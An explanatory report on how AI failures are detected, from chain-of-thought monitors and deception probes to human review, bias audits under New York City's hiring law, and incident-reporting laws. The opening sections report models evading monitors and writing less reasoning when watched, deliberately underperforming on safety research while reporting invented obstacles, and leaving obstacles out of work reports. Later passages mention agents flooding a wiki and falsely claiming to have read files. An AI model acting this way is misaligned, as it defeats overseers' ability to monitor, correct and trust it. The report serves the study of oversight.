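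Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether models could alter their reasoning text on instruction. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra did so 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In some tests, Astra also wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor would read it.

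OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade the monitors, so it shows an ability more than a tendency. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, and said Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

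Part of the support for that last claim comes from a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as its predecessor. If the flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, the drop could reflect better behaviour, less visible reasoning, or both.

The cause of the decline is also unclear. OpenAI told Axios (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026) that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company did not intend this. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can repeat internal processing without producing any text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the approach further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

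A later OpenAI report, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, describes a failure that reading the chain of thought mostly missed. Researchers noticed that during safety research, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

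A comparison of matched coding tasks showed that Astra did worse when the prompt presented the work as safety research. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria, compared with about 16% when the prompt presented the work as capabilities research. This kind of paired-input test works whether or not the model writes down a reason, but it does not establish a motive. Marcus Williams, commenting on the findings, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model may find safety tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them openly.

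According to OpenAI's documentation, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It is also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its work reports. A user who relies on both the report and the reasoning would therefore get less protection from each.

### Reading internal activity

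Probes can monitor a model that writes little or misleading reasoning, and Financial Express reports that OpenAI is investigating this kind of monitoring. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

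If only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, about nine in ten alarms from such a probe would be false. A probe also needs labelled examples of the failure it is meant to detect, and it may miss kinds of failure that those examples leave out.

Ordinary mistakes are harder to detect than lies, because the model may contain no internal sign that anything is wrong. The probes in *Masked by Consensus* could predict whether a model's answers were right, but on most questions a probe on another model did as well. The paper cites Seo and colleagues, who found that much of the accuracy of such probes comes from superficial patterns in the questions. It also cites Xiao and colleagues, whose predictors, trained on records of past answers, did about as well as probes on the model itself. For these errors, a good record of which questions its model tends to get wrong may give a company most of the benefit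 of probing.

Outsiders usually can't use probes because the companies behind the leading commercial models do not give access to hidden states. Badea and colleagues also showed with X-ray classifiers that a large internal change may have no effect on what the system does.

### Human reviewers

People decide how to respond to most alarms and also review outputs directly, but their judgement is not independent of the system if they see its answer first. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

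Explanations may not protect users from a biased model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians in 2023 on written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without help. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, which was not a statistically significant improvement over showing the predictions alone.

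Asking people to think before they see the advice seems to work better. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried several ways to do this, such as having people decide for themselves first or wait for the system's suggestion. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice with an explanation straight away. But they liked these designs least, so an employer may find the designs hard to keep in place.

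Reviewers may stop responding if there are too many false alarms. For the newer sepsis model, Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were wrong. The researchers suggest a quick check by a bedside nurse or a team discussion to sort real cases from false alarms.

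An organisation can also measure what share of failures its reviewers notice by mixing known failures into their work, as airports do when they project images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The measured share will be too high if the planted failures are easier to spot than the real ones.

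## Audits, incident reports and the law

A company that runs these checks may still keep the results to itself, because publishing them can drive away customers and outsiders rarely see its logs or tests. Audits and incident reports are the main ways outsiders learn of failures that neither the system nor its developer has reported voluntarily. Several governments now require one or both, but requiring audits achieves little if nobody checks their quality, as New York City has found with hiring tools.

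### Who audits, and with what access

In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine its system. They can have access to everything, but their employer decides what happens to the findings. OpenAI's alignment blog describes an example in which language models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse, then assess whether the chatbot did something wrong to cause it. Outsiders can't repeat this search without the conversations. The search would also probably miss a false report by the chatbot if the user believed it, because that user would have no reason to be upset.

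In a commissioned audit, the developer pays an outside firm and usually controls what the firm can examine. A fully independent auditor picks its own questions and does not depend on the developer for money, but may have only public information, as ProPublica did when it investigated COMPAS. Some arrangements fall in between. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models for tendencies such as flattery and helping with misuse. They did so with some external safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers could not have arranged.

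An auditor often counts as independent under the law even if the company being audited pays the fee, as long as the two have no other financial ties.

The failures an auditor can find depend on access. For an automated hiring system, the possibilities include:

| Access | What an auditor could do | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Submit the same résumé under different names | Decisions that depend on the name |
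| Logs | Check which résumés an agent opened before ranking them | False accounts of the work |
| Training data | Compare past managers' ratings with later job performance | Label bias |
| Model weights | Edit the hidden states that represent race or gender | Information that affects decisions without appearing in the reasoning |

Developers resist giving outsiders their models' weights, which are valuable and easy to copy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions a compromise in which auditors run any test they like through an interface without seeing the weights.

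### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It applies to employers in New York City that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions, if the tool replaces human judgement or outweighs every other criterion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

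The auditor has to calculate the selection rate, the share of applicants the tool advances, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The impact ratio of group $g$ is

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{\text{selection rate}_g}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 200 of the men and 126 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, so the women's impact ratio is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The callback rates for Black and white names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment give a ratio of 0.67, which is below that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular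 law.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may reveal little about who gets an interview. If 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 30 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33.

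### What the published audits contained

The city keeps no public collection of the audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them on company websites. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but only about 2% had posted an audit. This does not show how many broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool is important enough in their hiring to need an audit, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

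Of the audits they found, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

Many of the higher ratios are also uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If the tool selected $s$ of the $n$ known members of a group, and $x$ more applicants might belong to it, then

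$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose another 60 applicants in the example with 300 women did not state their sex. If all 60 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.52, and their impact ratio from 0.70 to 1.03. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. On the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure drops to 28%, which is still large.

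Other audits contained little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers, or use invented test data when there is too little real data. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so its ratios could not measure how the tool treats anyone. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to share results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. That may be legal, but an applicant to JetBlue could not tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

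Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. More than half of the audits included at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the comparison group is the one with the highest rate. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

### How the city enforced the law

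New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real violations, the department had found about 6% of them.

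The department relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Complaints are also a poor way to find this kind of failure, because rejected applicants see only their own results and few could know that a tool favours another group.

The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include routing complaints properly and having employers demonstrate their tools. Employers that break the law face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

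### Confidential reporting in aviation

Audits happen on a schedule, whereas people can file an incident report whenever they notice something has gone wrong. American aviation has had a confidential scheme for such reports, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers use it to report mistakes and near misses, including their own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, funds the scheme, but the reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone and removes identifying details before adding a report to a public database.

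The FAA cannot use a report to penalise the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will usually waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and the person has a clean record for the past five years. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a reason to report the error even if nobody else seems to have noticed.

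The number of reports does not measure how often errors happen. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors one year and report 20% of them, then make 800 the next year and report 40%. Reports rise from 200 to 320 even though errors fall by a fifth. Reports are more useful for working out how an error happened and how to prevent it.

### AI incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on the news, not on confidential reports from people who work with the systems. Members of the public submit press reports to the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, and editors group them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories and adds AI-written summaries.

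The monitor labels events as incidents or hazards, and these categories are broad enough to include a company reorganisation. OECD's entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) was included because the article mentioned AI systems that could help people make biological weapons or could carry out hacking themselves.

A count of entries therefore depends on what journalists cover and how the monitor classifies it. Everyday failures, such as a coding agent falsely telling a developer that a service is "healthy", are likely to be missing because newspapers don't report them.

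### OpenAI's disclosure framework

An AI company's employees can see failures that never reach the press. Under the framework that OpenAI published with its six cases in September 2026, any employee can flag suspected misalignment to the company's safety and alignment teams. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving third parties, will take longer. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been one of these, according to *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026). Legal and security obligations can delay any report. An employee whose request for disclosure is turned down can take it to senior leadership.

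Each OpenAI incident report covers what happened, any harm it caused and how the company discovered it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Like aviation's reports, OpenAI's do not measure how often incidents occur. A separate agency receives and publishes aviation's reports, whereas OpenAI itself decides whether to publish reports that might embarrass it.

Shortly before the framework came out, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers used the edit history to reconstruct deleted pages. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents were responsible. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour,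 warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it. The company replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had made it public.

The new framework covers misbehaviour that falls short of a security breach, so the wiki episode would probably qualify today. The earliest of the six cases was 11 months old when OpenAI published it. The deadlines should help with cases staff have already identified, but they can't help with failures nobody at the company has noticed.

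The framework is voluntary, and no common standard exists for what AI developers should disclose. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on proposals for reporting incidents to the American government.

### Reporting duties in law

Some reporting is already compulsory, or soon will be:

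| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
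| In effect from | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU AI Act has the broadest definition of a reportable failure. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore qualify. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after release, which could reveal problems that no user has reported.

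These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The monitoring and reporting duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they should have little practical effect before those dates.

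Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines of two to 15 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that those deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category.

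California's SB 53 explicitly covers deception by a model, which is unusual. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that hides mistakes from its user would rarely meet that standard, and an agent's false claim to have read 221 files would fall far below it.

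Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives Illinois's deadlines. Like California, the state protects whistleblowers, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that SB 315 also creates confidential channels for employees who raise safety concerns. This brings Illinois a little closer to the aviation scheme, although employees report a developer's failures rather than, like pilots, their own mistakes.

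### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

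Auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the state. The state will therefore have an official copy of every report, which avoids one of New York City's problems.

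Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, is an example of self-reported compliance. It explains how the company's practices fit the rules in California and the EU, and lists monitoring after release and, where relevant, investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. California does not require an outside auditor to check each year that the company follows this framework.

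### The dispute over mandatory audits

One reason to make audits compulsory is that developers, like their systems, may have information about a failure and still not report it. OpenAI's silence about the wiki is one example. In other cases, the developer may not have the information, or may have measured the wrong thing, as with Epic's sepsis model and the health-cost tool. Outsiders needed hospital records to find those faults. A law could give auditors similar access to systems whose developers would otherwise refuse it, but only if the law specifies that access, which Local Law 144 does not.

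Opponents object to the cost, particularly if each state writes its own rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork of state laws and notes that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. The patchwork may be less burdensome than it sounds, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds used in California and New York. Cost is a weak objection to the Illinois audits, since only companies with large revenues have to pay for them. It is a stronger objection for an ordinary employer that buys one hiring tool. Letting employers share an audit lowers the cost, but it leads to audits that contain little or none of the employer's own data.

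Standards are a harder problem because frontier AI has few established auditing practices. An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed rules that took decades to develop. SB 315 requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but early auditors will have to decide for themselves much of what that means. New York City's auditors could not consistently apply even the definition of an impact ratio, which is calculated with a single division.

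Auditors may also be reluctant to criticise the clients who pay them. SB 315 bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The developer could hire a different auditor after a bad report, a practice known as opinion shopping.

A two-year experiment outside AI gives good evidence on this problem. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment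 changed several things at once, it doesn't show which of them mattered most. It does suggest that how a law organises audits can matter as much as whether it requires them, and Illinois still lets the client choose the auditor.

Even an honest and competent auditor can measure the wrong thing. Local Law 144 audits cover race and sex but not age or disability. They would also miss many of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found with paired applications. If a model accepts 50% of one group and 45% of another because of their names alone, the impact ratio is 0.9, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Frontier safety laws mostly concern catastrophes, so an auditor in Illinois could find a developer compliant even if its agents routinely claim to have read files they never opened.
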